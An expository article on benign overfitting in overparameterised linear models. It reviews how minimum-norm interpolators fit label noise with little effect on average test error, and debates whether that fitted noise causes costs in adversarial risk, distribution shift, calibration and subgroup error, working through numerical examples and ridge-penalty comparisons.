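# Hidden costs of benign overfitting: adversarial perturbation, distribution shift, calibration and subgroup error

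## Fitting noise without raising the average test error

Benign overfitting occurs when a statistical model fits every label in its training data exactly, including the mistakes, and still predicts new data almost as well as any model could. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as the price of a house or the species of bird in a photograph. Most labels contain some noise, the part of the label that the input does not determine, such as a measurement error or a class that an annotator flipped by accident. A model interpolates when it reproduces every training label, including any noise.

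Statistics textbooks long advised against fitting noise in the training data. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, quote one that calls interpolating fits "unlikely to predict future data well at all". They also cite experiments that cast doubt on this advice, in which ordinary deep neural networks, trained until they fitted a standard set of images perfectly, gave respectable predictions on new images even when a significant share of the training labels was wrong.

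The word "benign" refers only to the standard risk, also called excess risk. This is the model's average error on fresh data from the training distribution minus the error of the best possible predictor, which is subtracted because nobody can predict the noise in a fresh label. Overfitting is benign when the standard risk approaches zero as the training set grows.

### Models that fit the same noise and predict differently

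Training error is zero for both benign and harmful interpolators, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) gives a small example. The label depends on one feature with eight possible values, and is flipped at random in 10 or 20 per cent of cases depending on that value. Sixteen other yes-or-no features carry no information. The best possible classifier errs 15 per cent of the time. Five learning methods, each trained on 4,096 examples, fitted practically every training label. On fresh data, the error rate of a full-depth decision tree was 13.1 percentage points higher than that of the best possible classifier. The gap was 12.5 points for the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, 0.5 points for a random forest (an average over many trees), and 0.1 points for a method that Nikolaou built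 for the purpose.

The purpose-built method keeps the training set as a look-up table. For an input in the table, it returns the stored label, even if it is wrong. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples that share the informative feature, so a single wrong label rarely changes a new prediction. Nikolaou proves that every interpolator must store the same amount of label noise, which is 0.595 bits per training label in this example. Interpolators differ in how much of that noise affects their predictions on new inputs.

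Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, find the same split in less contrived methods. The predictor is the sum of a simple component, which provides the prediction, and a "spiky" component, which fits the noise at the training points and contributes little elsewhere. In some methods the spikes are built in. A kernel smoother, for instance, averages nearby labels, and it interpolates if a label's weight grows without limit as the distance to its training point shrinks. A separate setting controls how widely it averages. Linear regression has no such setting, and its split comes from the geometry of the data, which is harder to see. Most of the theory concerns this case.

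### The minimum-norm interpolator

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of p input features. If p is greater than the number of training examples, n, the model is overparameterised, and infinitely many choices of weights fit every label. The minimum-norm interpolator is the choice with the smallest sum of squared weights. If X is the n-by-p matrix of training inputs and y is the vector of labels, its weights are θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

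This choice matters because gradient descent, which trains a model by taking small steps that lower the training error, reaches this interpolator when the weights start at zero. By contrast, Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, note that the popular optimiser Adam, in various regimes, selects the interpolator whose largest weight is smallest. They also prove that the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights can have an excess risk that grows with the sample size, even on well-behaved data. Whether overfitting is benign therefore depends on both the data and the interpolator, and changing the optimiser can make it harmful.

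The link to neural networks is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes a very wide network whose weights barely change in training. Such a network behaves like a linear model with a very large number of features. Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly cover this case, because it assumes inputs built from statistically independent components, and the NTK features violate that assumption.

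### How the tail takes up the noise

We can always rotate the input features into uncorrelated directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along these directions. Suppose the first k directions, the head, have large variance and carry the signal, meaning the true weights are nonzero only along them. The tail consists of the very many remaining directions, each with tiny variance. Let γ be the sum of the tail variances.

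Each training input then has a tail part, a long list of small coordinates. In so many dimensions, any two independent tail parts are nearly orthogonal, and each has a squared length close to γ. Moving the weights along one example's tail part therefore changes the prediction for that example and barely affects the others. If the head alone misses an example's label by e, adding e/γ times that example's tail part to the weights corrects the error and adds about e²/γ to their squared norm.

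The e²/γ that each head error e adds to the squared norm also determines the head weights. The minimum-norm solution minimises the squared head weights plus the sum of all the e²/γ. Multiplying through by γ turns this into the sum of squared head errors plus γ times the squared head weights, which is ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty of size γ on squared weights. The interpolator therefore contains an ordinary regularised regression on k features that does not itself interpolate the data. As long as γ is small compared with n times the head variances, the penalty barely shrinks the head weights.

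The tail part of a fresh input is nearly at right angles to those of all n training inputs, so the corrections barely change its prediction. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, describe such a test point as very likely orthogonal to the subspace that the training inputs span. The overlap between a fresh tail part and a training one, divided by γ, averages zero, and its variance is the sum of the squared tail variances divided by γ². Each of the n corrections carries noise of variance about σ², the noise variance of the labels, so together they add about σ² times n times that ratio to the variance of the prediction.

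The corrections need not be small. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which replacing one training example can noticeably change the fitted predictor, but mostly in directions that contribute little to the average error.

### Effective ranks and the conditions for benign overfitting

Bartlett and colleagues express how long and how even the tail is with two "effective ranks":

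```
r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)
```

Both ranks count the tail directions but are lower when the variances are unequal. They equal m if the tail has m directions of equal variance, and are close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. The rank r_k determines where the tail begins, because k is the smallest number for which r_k is at least a constant times n. With a lower r_k, one or a few strong directions would dominate the tail, and the tail parts of different examples would no longer be nearly at right angles. The rank R_k measures how thinly the noise spreads, and 1/R_k is the overlap ratio from the calculation above.

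With k chosen this way, the part of the excess risk that comes from fitting noise is roughly

```
σ² (k/n + n/R_k)
```

The first term is the usual error from estimating k weights from n examples, and the second is the error from the tail. Bartlett and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match this formula up to constant factors, so it also identifies when overfitting is not benign. If k is at least a fixed fraction of n, the excess risk never falls below a fixed fraction of the noise variance, however large n grows.

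The penalty that the tail imposes also adds to the test error by distorting the signal. The original theorem controls this distortion by requiring r_0/n to go to zero, meaning that the total variance of the data, divided by the variance in its largest direction, must be small compared with the sample size. By the original definition, overfitting is benign when r_0/n, k/n and n/R_k all go to zero.

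Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, replaced the condition on r_0 with a much sharper account of the distortion, or bias. Any signal in the tail is lost, so its full variance is added to the error. Signal in the head is only shrunk, which adds (γ/n)² times the sum of θᵢ²/λᵢ over the head directions, where θᵢ is the true weight in direction i. The condition for benign overfitting therefore depends on how the true weights line up with the high-variance directions, as well as on the variances themselves. Lecué and Shang (2022), in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property*, proved a matching lower bound for any given true weights, which made the condition necessary as well as sufficient. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, treat this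 characterisation as settled and derive sufficient conditions for interpolators that minimise other norms.

In theory, how easily data meet these conditions depends on the dimension of the space. For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, they are very restrictive. When the variance in the kth direction falls off as k^(−α) ln(k+1)^(−β), Bartlett and colleagues find that the conditions hold only if α = 1 and β > 1. The conditions are easier to meet in a finite space whose dimension grows faster than the sample size. There, a few high-variance directions plus a small, equal amount of variance in every direction are enough, provided the small amount is neither too large in total nor exponentially small.

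The conditions can also be fragile. In *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026) construct a change to the covariance that raises the limiting excess risk from zero to about 0.17σ², even though the relative size of the change shrinks to zero. But they show that adding a few directions with very large variance does almost no harm. The effect depends on how many directions are near the borderline between fitted and ignored.

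### A worked example

In this example, there are n = 100 training examples and the label noise has variance 1. The head has five directions of variance 1. The tail has 100,000 directions of variance 0.00001, so its total variance γ is also 1. The true weights lie entirely in the head and have norm 1. A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1.

For k below 5 the rank r_k is at most 6, far short of n. At k = 5 it jumps to 1/0.00001 = 100,000, and R_5 is 100,000 as well. The noise term is then 5/100 + 100/100,000 = 0.051. The shrinkage of the signal costs (1/100)² = 0.0001, and nothing is lost in the tail because the tail holds no signal. (The older bound would have allowed a distortion of the order of √(6/100), about 0.24, which shows how much Tsigler and Bartlett gained.)

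These bounds hold only up to constants. Imanov and colleagues use a more exact approximation that is standard in the field. The threshold κ is the value at which the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) over all directions equals n, here about 0.0105, and d is the sum of λᵢ²/(λᵢ + κ)², about 4.99. The noise contributes σ²d/(n − d), or 0.0525, and the distortion of the signal contributes 0.0001, so the excess risk is about 0.053. Although the model fits 100 noisy labels exactly, its mean squared error on fresh data is about 1.05, compared with a best possible value of 1.

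The same formula gives two useful comparisons:

| Fit | Noise, through the head | Noise, through the tail | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator, 100,000 tail directions | 0.052 | 0.001 | 0.053 |
| Least squares on the five head directions only | 0.053 | none | 0.053 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator, 200 tail directions of variance 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.905 | 1.004 |

Someone who knew in advance which five directions mattered and used only those would do no better than the interpolator. Nearly all of the 0.053 comes from learning five weights from 100 examples, and fitting the noise adds almost nothing. The last row has the same total tail variance, but spread over fewer directions with more variance in each. R_5 drops to 200, the tail parts of different inputs overlap, and the model does no better than one that always predicts zero. Researchers call such a case tempered if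 the excess risk settles at a positive level as data grow, which happens here when the tail stays at twice the size of the training set. They call it catastrophic if the excess risk grows without limit.

### Four measures that the average leaves out

An excess risk of 0.053 is an average over inputs like those in training, and it measures only the model's predictions. At least four things that users care about can go wrong without changing it much.

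Calibration error is the gap between the confidence a classifier assigns to its predictions and how often they are correct. In Nikolaou's example, a classifier could match the best possible error rate of 15 per cent while assigning 99 per cent confidence to every prediction. Its confidence would be 14 percentage points too high even though its excess error would be zero.

Worst-group error is the error on the subgroup where the model does worst. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the data and the model gets 60 per cent of that group's cases wrong, the group adds 0.6 percentage points to the average error.

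Adversarial risk is the average error when each test input is moved to the point within a small fixed distance where the model's error is largest. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, define it for linear models using squared error and Euclidean distance.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. Target risk is the excess error on inputs from the new distribution, called the target. Covariate shift occurs, for example, when a model trained on one hospital's patients is used on another's, if the mix of patients differs but the disease is the same.

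For linear models, a single formula connects adversarial and target risk to standard risk. Standard risk is the sum over all directions of λᵢ(θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ)², the squared error in each fitted weight multiplied by the variance of the training inputs in that direction. In the worked example, the multiplier is 1 for a head direction and 0.00001 for a tail direction. The squared errors in the tail weights could therefore total 100, a hundred times the squared norm of the true weights, and raise standard risk by only 0.001. Tang and colleagues write target risk as the same formula with the same errors, but with multipliers from the covariance of the new inputs, which may vary far more in the tail than the training inputs did. Adversarial risk includes a term in the squared norm of the fitted weights, in which head and tail directions count equally, because an attacker's perturbations don't have to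 follow the covariance of any inputs.

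## Three views on whether average test error is a safe guide

Researchers disagree about how much a low average test error reveals about the other four measures. On the harmless-interpolation view, fitting noise does no damage and may help. On the fitted-noise view, it does damage that the average test error doesn't show. On the other-causes view, the damage would occur even without noise, because it comes from the training rule, the loss function or the data. Most of the papers cover only one or two of the measures, so a researcher could consistently hold one view about adversarial perturbation and another about calibration.

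### The case that interpolation is harmless or helpful

Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, argues that interpolating predictors often perform about as well as the best possible ones, and that good practice in deep learning is closer to interpolation than to the classical advice. Belkin cites a 2017 tutorial in which the deep learning researcher Ruslan Salakhutdinov told practitioners to "make sure you hit the zero training error". Belkin acknowledges that interpolation is not necessary for good predictions, that some models provably do better with regularisation, and that the argument assumes training and test data come from the same distribution.

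The theory behind this view starts from the idea that the tail penalises the head weights. If the tail already regularises the model, an explicit ridge penalty may be unnecessary. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2018), in *Optimal ridge penalty for real-world high-dimensional data can be zero or negative*, tested this on data from 64 rats, predicting ten clinical measurements from the activity of 3,116 genes. When they used only 50 randomly chosen genes, the test error had a clear minimum at a positive penalty, and smaller penalties gave much worse predictions. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements. For four others, a penalty close to zero was nearly as good as the best one.

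The best penalty can even be below zero. A negative penalty rewards large weights, which cancels some of the shrinkage that the tail imposes. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives a simple formula for the case where d useful predictors have equal variance and many noise variables make up the tail:

```
best explicit penalty = d σ² / ‖θ‖² − penalty supplied by the tail
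```

In the worked example of the previous section, d is 5, the noise variance σ² and the squared norm of the true weights ‖θ‖² are both 1, and the tail supplies an implicit penalty of 1. The best explicit penalty is therefore 4. Adding it to the interpolator would lower the excess risk only slightly, from about 0.053 to 0.050. If the tail had a total variance of 20, spread over enough directions, the best explicit penalty would be −15.

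Kobak and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 64 training examples and weakly correlated, equally useful predictors. The best penalty was 31 with 50 predictors, fell below zero at about 600, and reached −150 with 1,000. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) confirms the effect with an exact large-sample theory and includes examples of two-layer neural networks that benefit from zero or negative regularisation.

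This result depends on the direction of the true weights. According to earlier theorems, the best penalty is always positive when the true weights point in a random direction. In the simulation, they point along the direction of greatest variance. Kobak and colleagues argue that real data are often closer to their simulation, because regression on the high-variance directions alone works well for many data sets. They add that their results do not explain deep networks.

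A negative optimal penalty is a good argument against adding a positive one, but not quite an argument for interpolation, because a model with a negative penalty overshoots its training labels. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) constructs an extreme case without label noise. The signal lies in one direction with variance 100, and 50,000 irrelevant directions each have variance 1. Every training label is 1, and a model that always predicts zero has a test error of 1. By the paper's formulas, an interpolator trained on 15 examples learns only 3 per cent of the correct signal weight and has a test error of 0.94. The best linear combination of the same 15 examples has a test error of 0.25, but it predicts 25.75 on every training example.

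Supporters of this view also make arguments about adversarial attacks and distribution shift. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible adversarial risk, provided that the perturbations are moderate and the classifiers are trained on inputs perturbed to maximise their loss (adversarial training). Models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also often more accurate on other distributions.

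Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that fitting every label is sometimes necessary. Suppose the data contain many rare subgroups, some with only one training example each. A model can learn such a subgroup only by memorising the label of that example. But nothing in the data distinguishes a correctly labelled lone example from a mislabelled one, so a model that memorises the correct labels has to memorise the wrong ones too. Limits on memorisation, such as those imposed to protect privacy, then reduce accuracy more for some subgroups than for others.

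In Feldman's argument, memorising wrong labels does not itself improve predictions, but it is a drawback worth accepting. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) contrasts this with benign-overfitting theory, where standard methods that do not interpolate reach the optimal error under the same conditions. The drawback also has to be small. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), lists the argument's assumptions, which include a low noise rate and rare subgroups that together make up a significant share of the data, such as 5 to 10 per cent.

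### The case that fitted noise causes the costs

When a linear model overfits benignly, most of the label noise it fits goes into the tail weights, which barely affect standard risk. According to the fitted-noise view, these weights matter as soon as the inputs stop following the training distribution.

Hao and Zhang support this claim by considering what happens without label noise. The minimum-norm interpolator is then a projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs, so its norm is no larger than that of the true weights. If small input changes have little effect on the true function, they also have little effect on the interpolator. With enough label noise, adversarial risk grows without limit while standard risk goes to zero. Hao and Zhang conclude that the vulnerability comes from fitting the noise.

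Similar results exist for classifiers. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives conditions on the data under which any classifier that fits the noisy labels is vulnerable to attack. In one example, a model that fits every label remains accurate on ordinary inputs but loses its accuracy under attack, while a model that represents the inputs differently makes some training errors but has high accuracy with or without attacks. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theory by proving that fitted noise produces adversarial risk once the training set is large enough. But its experiments suggest that naturally occurring label errors do less harm than the uniformly random flips most theorems assume, so that the damage depends on the type of noise as well as the amount.

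Many researchers also blame memorisation for overconfidence, an explanation that Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) describe and dispute in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. On this account, a model large enough to memorise its training labels can keep reducing its loss by enlarging its weights, which pushes its confidence towards 100 per cent. If the labels are partly random, that confidence is too high.

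### Equal test error and different behaviour

The fitted-noise view requires that models with the same average error can behave very differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) provide the best-known evidence for this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They train the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the initial weights. They then run "stress tests", which measure performance on inputs or subgroups that the ordinary test set does not examine separately.

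In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs:

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 percentage points |

A model one standard deviation above the mean and a model one standard deviation below it differ by 0.2 percentage points on ordinary images and by 4.8 points on pixelated ones. The ordinary test score would therefore be a poor way to choose the model that handles pixelated images best. D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medical imaging, where models with nearly equal average performance differed in calibration on images from an unseen type of camera and in accuracy across skin types.

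These experiments are strong evidence that average error can hide differences between models, but weak evidence about the cause. The models differed in their random seeds, and the experiments did not vary how much label noise they fitted. D'Amour and colleagues also found an increase in risk that fitted noise cannot explain. Minimum-norm interpolators trained on noiseless labels had equal standard risk, yet a small, adversarially chosen shift raised the risk about threefold.

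### The case that the costs have other causes

Some researchers agree that interpolation is harmful but do not think the harm requires noise. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) study a linear classifier trained on data from two environments, such as two hospitals, in *Malign Overfitting*. One feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation to the label varies. They measure the classifier's error in the environment where it does worst, which may be one absent from training.

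In some classification problems with a spurious feature, any learning rule that separates the training classes with a positive margin (the distance between the training points and the boundary where the prediction changes) provably has a worst-environment error of at least 50 per cent, with probability at least 99 per cent. A two-stage algorithm that does not interpolate can make the error as low as desired in the same setting. Interpolating classifiers that ignore the spurious feature exist, but the training data do not contain enough information to identify them.

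The failure in this model comes from fitting every example in a space with far more dimensions than examples. Wrong labels cannot be the cause, because the model has no flipped labels. The result therefore supports critics of interpolation but counts against the narrower claim that noise is the cause.

Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, reach a similar conclusion about attacks. In their linear regression problem, the labels are exact and a ridge penalty does not improve standard risk, the average test error. But when an attacker may move each input by a distance of 0.4 without changing its correct label, the best penalty is positive. They point out that the argument that regularisation is redundant came from studies of standard risk.

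Bai and colleagues prove that ordinary logistic regression is overconfident even when it has far more training examples than parameters and cannot memorise them. Ranade and Sahai add a case in which a model needs more training examples to become robust than to reach good test error. Their best linear predictor has a leftover component in the irrelevant directions, which barely affects random test inputs but which an attacker can exploit. This case again has no label noise, and the model does not interpolate.

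In response to Donhauser and colleagues, Hao and Zhang describe the adversarial effect in that work as mild, comparable to that of the function being learned, whereas fitted noise can make adversarial risk grow without limit. The two results can both be true, since a model might be moderately vulnerable with clean labels and much more vulnerable with noisy ones. The dispute would then be about which source of vulnerability matters more in practice.

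### Predictions and possible counterevidence

The three views lead to different expectations for each measure. Their supporters have not spelled out every entry in this table, so some entries extend their arguments:

| Measure | Harmless interpolation | Fitted noise | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | An interpolator is about as robust as a regularised model with the same test error | Vulnerability rises with the amount of noise fitted | Vulnerability remains with clean labels |
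| Shifts | Error after the shift follows error before it | Error rises most when new inputs vary in the directions that store noise | Error depends on spurious features and on what the training data leave undetermined |
| Confidence | Interpolation adds no overconfidence | Overconfidence rises with the amount of noise fitted | Overconfidence also occurs in small models and depends on the loss |
| Subgroups | Memorising labels helps rare groups | Wrong labels do most harm in groups with few examples | Groups do badly because of imbalance or spurious features, even with clean labels |

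The most direct way to compare the views is to vary the label noise while keeping the inputs, model and training rule the same. It would count against the harmless-interpolation view if another measure, such as adversarial risk, rose steeply with the noise while standard risk stayed near its minimum. It would also count against that view if models that stop short of interpolation had the same standard risk and were consistently better on the other measures. Feldman's argument about subgroups would be weaker if most of the examples a model has to memorise were mislabelled.

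If correcting the training labels left these harms unchanged, that would count against the fitted-noise view. So would a practical training method that fitted all the noise and still produced a robust, well-calibrated model. Chen and colleagues give a partial example, which covers only adversarial attacks on linear classifiers with moderate perturbations.

The other-causes view would be much weaker if the problems disappeared when the labels were clean and returned when noise was added. Its supporters can cite theorems in which a problem occurs without noise, but each theorem shows only that noise is unnecessary in the setting it covers. Noise could still be the main cause in other settings.

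## Why linear models that fit noise can be attacked with small perturbations

The fitted-noise view is most clearly supported in linear regression, where the damage an attacker can do is easy to calculate. The damage depends on standard risk and the length of the model's weight vector. Fitting noise can make that vector much longer while barely changing standard risk.

### Adversarial risk and the length of the weight vector

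Suppose a model with fitted weights θ̂ misses the true value for a fresh input x by u = xᵀ(θ̂ − θ). An attacker then adds a perturbation δ of Euclidean length at most α. The prediction changes by δᵀθ̂, the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its weight. For a given length, the change is largest when δ points along the weight vector, and it then equals α‖θ̂‖, where ‖θ̂‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. The attacker can push the prediction up or down, and chooses whichever adds to the existing error. The squared error becomes

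```
(|u| + α‖θ̂‖)² = u² + 2α‖θ̂‖|u| + α²‖θ̂‖²
```

The average of u² over fresh inputs is the standard risk. The middle term is never negative and never exceeds the sum of the other two, because 2ab ≤ a² + b² for any two numbers. Averaging therefore gives the bounds that Hao and Zhang use:

```
α²‖θ̂‖² + standard risk ≤ adversarial risk ≤ 2 (α²‖θ̂‖² + standard risk)
```

Standard risk and the squared norm ‖θ̂‖² thus determine adversarial risk to within a factor of two. Hao and Zhang compare the attacked prediction with the true value at the original input, so even the true weights have an adversarial risk of α²‖θ‖². A fitted model is much more vulnerable than the true model if its weight vector is much longer.

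### How fitted noise lengthens the vector

Correcting a training error e through the tail adds about e²/γ to the squared norm, where γ is the total tail variance. With n examples and label noise of variance σ², the squared errors sum to roughly nσ², so the corrections add about nσ²/γ in total.

Hao and Zhang prove that the squared norm is at least a constant times this amount. The noise contributes σ² times the sum of 1/μ over the n eigenvalues μ of the matrix XXᵀ, which measures how much the training inputs overlap. Bartlett and colleagues showed that when the tail is long and even enough, all the eigenvalues of the tail's part of XXᵀ are within a constant factor of γ. The k head directions can raise only k eigenvalues of the full matrix above that level, so each of the other n − k contributes at least a constant times 1/γ to the sum.

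Hao and Zhang prove in their first theorem that, under the conditions for benign overfitting and with enough label noise, standard risk goes to zero as the training set grows while adversarial risk grows without limit. This holds for any fixed perturbation length α above zero, however small.

This increase barely affects standard risk because the tail variances are small. If the tail has m directions of equal variance γ/m, squared tail weights that sum to about nσ²/γ add only about nσ²/m to standard risk. Spreading the same total variance over more directions makes this contribution arbitrarily small but does not shorten the weight vector.

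Every other linear interpolator of the same data has this problem too, because its weight vector is at least as long as the minimum-norm interpolator's. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least α² times the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator's weight vector. This includes the interpolators that minimise other norms, for which Barzilai and Shamir prove benign overfitting. The argument does not cover nonlinear interpolators. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) points out that results like Hao and Zhang's depend heavily on the linear model and the distribution of the data.

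### How much noise is enough

The theorem requires σ² to be much larger than γ/n, the total tail variance divided by the number of training examples, in the sense that nσ²/γ grows without limit. The noise can shrink to zero as the training set grows, as long as σ² shrinks more slowly than γ/n.

Without noise, the interpolator's weights are Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xθ, which is a projection of θ and so cannot be longer than θ. Hao and Zhang therefore blame the fitted noise for the model's vulnerability to small perturbations.

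That conclusion is sound for the unlimited growth they study. But a regularised model might have an even lower adversarial risk than an interpolator of clean labels, so the interpolator may not be as robust as it could be.

### The worked example under attack

In the worked example, n is 100, σ² and γ are both 1, and the interpolator's standard risk is about 0.053. Regressing on the five head directions uses up five degrees of freedom, so the squared training errors sum to about 95. The corrections therefore add about 95/γ = 95 to the squared norm. The head weights add about 1, for a total of about 96, compared with 1 for the true weights.

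Suppose an attacker moves each input by α = 0.1, which is about 4 per cent of the typical input length of √6, or about 2.4. The lower bound on adversarial risk is then 0.01 × 96 + 0.053, or about 1.01, and the upper bound is twice that. If the inputs are normally distributed, the middle term can also be computed, and adversarial risk is about 1.37. The interpolator therefore does worse under this attack than a model that always predicts zero, which has an adversarial risk of exactly 1 because no perturbation can change its predictions.

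The attack shifts each prediction by 0.1 × √96, or 0.98, which is about as much as the true values vary. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction would typically shift it by only 0.003. Even the tail part of a fresh input, which is ten times as long as the attack, contributes about 0.03 to the prediction.

The perturbation is short, but almost all of it lies along the tail weights, where it is about 30 times as large as the natural variation of the inputs, so ordinary inputs almost never look like this. The result matters if someone can construct inputs deliberately, or if the inputs happen to shift in that direction, but it does not predict errors under random disturbance.

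More data makes adversarial risk worse. With 1,000 training examples and the same total tail variance spread over 10 million directions, standard risk falls to about 0.005, but the squared norm rises to about 996 and adversarial risk rises to about 10.

Cleaner labels reduce both the squared norm of the learned weights and the adversarial risk. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 0.01 (γ/n), fitting the noise adds only about 0.95 to the squared norm, bringing it to 1.9, and adversarial risk is between 0.02 and 0.04. With no noise, the squared norm is 0.99, just below that of the true weights.

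### Adding a ridge penalty

An explicit ridge penalty of 9 adds to the tail's implicit penalty of 1, making the total regularisation 10. The table shows results for this penalty and two others, using the same approximation as before. The last column also assumes normally distributed inputs. Training error is the mean squared error on the noisy training labels.

| Total regularisation | Training error | Standard risk | Squared norm | Adversarial risk, α = 0.1 |
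|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (interpolator) | 0 | 0.053 | 96 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.050 | 4.8 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.052 | 1.8 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1.19 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

At a total of 10, standard risk is practically unchanged, while the squared norm falls from 96 to 1.8. The model now adds e/10 times an example's tail part instead of e times it. Each correction therefore adds a hundred times less to the squared norm, and the corrections' total contribution falls from 95 to about 0.95. However, the model no longer interpolates, because each correction removes only a tenth of the error that the head leaves.

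Standard risk alone is a poor guide to choosing the penalty here. Among the first three rows, it differs by only 0.003, which would be hard to detect on a validation set with noise of variance 1, while adversarial risk differs by a factor of more than ten.

Choosing the penalty that minimises standard risk can increase vulnerability to attack. In the previous section's variant with a total tail variance of 20, the best explicit penalty for standard risk was −15. Moving from no penalty to −15 lowers standard risk from about 0.066 to 0.050, but it raises the squared norm from about 6 to 77 because a negative penalty magnifies the corrections that store the noise.

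In *Robust Linear Regression*, Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) give a more general result for early stopping, which halts gradient descent before the model fits the labels completely. They show that early-stopped gradient descent is as robust as possible to Euclidean attacks, up to a constant factor. But its robustness can be arbitrarily far from the best possible when the size of an attack is measured with more weight on some directions than others.

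### The trade-off theorem for ridge regression

Hao and Zhang's second theorem seems to contradict the example. They write in their introduction that standard and adversarial risk "cannot be simultaneously small with any choice of regularization parameter". The theorem is narrower. Under additional conditions, it shows that for every positive ridge penalty, the following sum grows without limit as the training set grows:

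```
    standard risk of ridge            adversarial risk of ridge
--------------------------------  +  ---------------------------
‖θ‖² × standard risk of interpolator            α²
```

No choice of penalty can keep both terms bounded. But the first term compares the ridge model's standard risk with the interpolator's, and both may be going to zero. A ridge model's adversarial risk can therefore stay bounded while its standard risk vanishes, provided the standard risk does so more slowly than the interpolator's.

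In one of Hao and Zhang's examples, the variances of the input directions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, over a number of directions that grows almost exponentially with n. The squared true weights fall off only slightly faster than the variances. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the interpolator's standard risk falls as n^(−1/4), while its squared norm grows as n^(1/4). A ridge penalty of about n^(−1/8) per training example keeps the squared norm bounded, but standard risk then falls only as n^(−1/8). With 100 million examples, and ignoring constants as well, these rates give a standard risk of 0.01 for the interpolator and 0.1 for the ridge model. Robustness substantially reduces accuracy here, but both risks can still be small.

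A penalty large enough to suppress the noise in the low-variance directions also suppresses part of the signal, because the signal extends into those directions. The theorem's additional conditions ensure this by requiring the variances and the squared true weights to fall off slowly, and the noise to be small enough that it doesn't drown out the signal.

The worked example does not meet these conditions, because its variances drop straight from 1 to 0.00001 and its tail contains no signal. If the total regularisation grows as √n, the ridge model's standard risk is about 6/n, compared with 5/n for the interpolator. The fitted noise then adds only about 1 to the squared norm at every sample size. Both terms in the theorem stay bounded, so the trade-off it describes does not occur here.

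Hao and Zhang describe such exceptions. If the variances or the true weights fall off rapidly, a model that uses only the first few directions can be accurate and robust. If the norm of the true weights is very small, a larger penalty lowers adversarial risk without noticeably slowing the improvement in standard risk. They also note that other researchers had already found robust linear classifiers that overfit benignly when label noise is low.

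They doubt that the exception for rapidly falling variances helps much in practice, because people usually don't know how many directions to keep. This is a fair objection to cutting off the tail but a weaker one to ridge regression. In the worked example, any total between 5 and 10 removes most of the vulnerability, and choosing it does not require knowing that the head has five directions. Whether a real problem resembles the worked example or the slowly decaying one depends on how much signal lies in the low-variance directions.

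### Adding features while the number of examples stays fixed

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, find that larger linear models can be more robust. They use the same minimum-norm interpolator, but increase the number of features m while keeping the number of training examples fixed. In their simplest model, the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. If r² is the squared norm of the true weights, the squared norm of the fitted weights is approximately

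```
r² n/m + σ² / (m/n − 1)
```

Both terms shrink as m grows, so Euclidean attacks do less damage. This agrees with Hao and Zhang's formula. The total variance here is m, so for large m the noise adds about nσ²/m to the squared norm, and this contribution goes to zero as m grows.

The increase in robustness has little value in this model, because the interpolator also captures less of the signal. With r² = 2 and σ² = 1, as in one of Ribeiro and Schön's experiments, and ten times as many features as examples, the interpolator's squared norm is only 0.31. But its standard risk is 1.91, barely below the risk of 2 for a model that always predicts zero. The overfitting is not benign, so the example does not conflict with Hao and Zhang's theorem.

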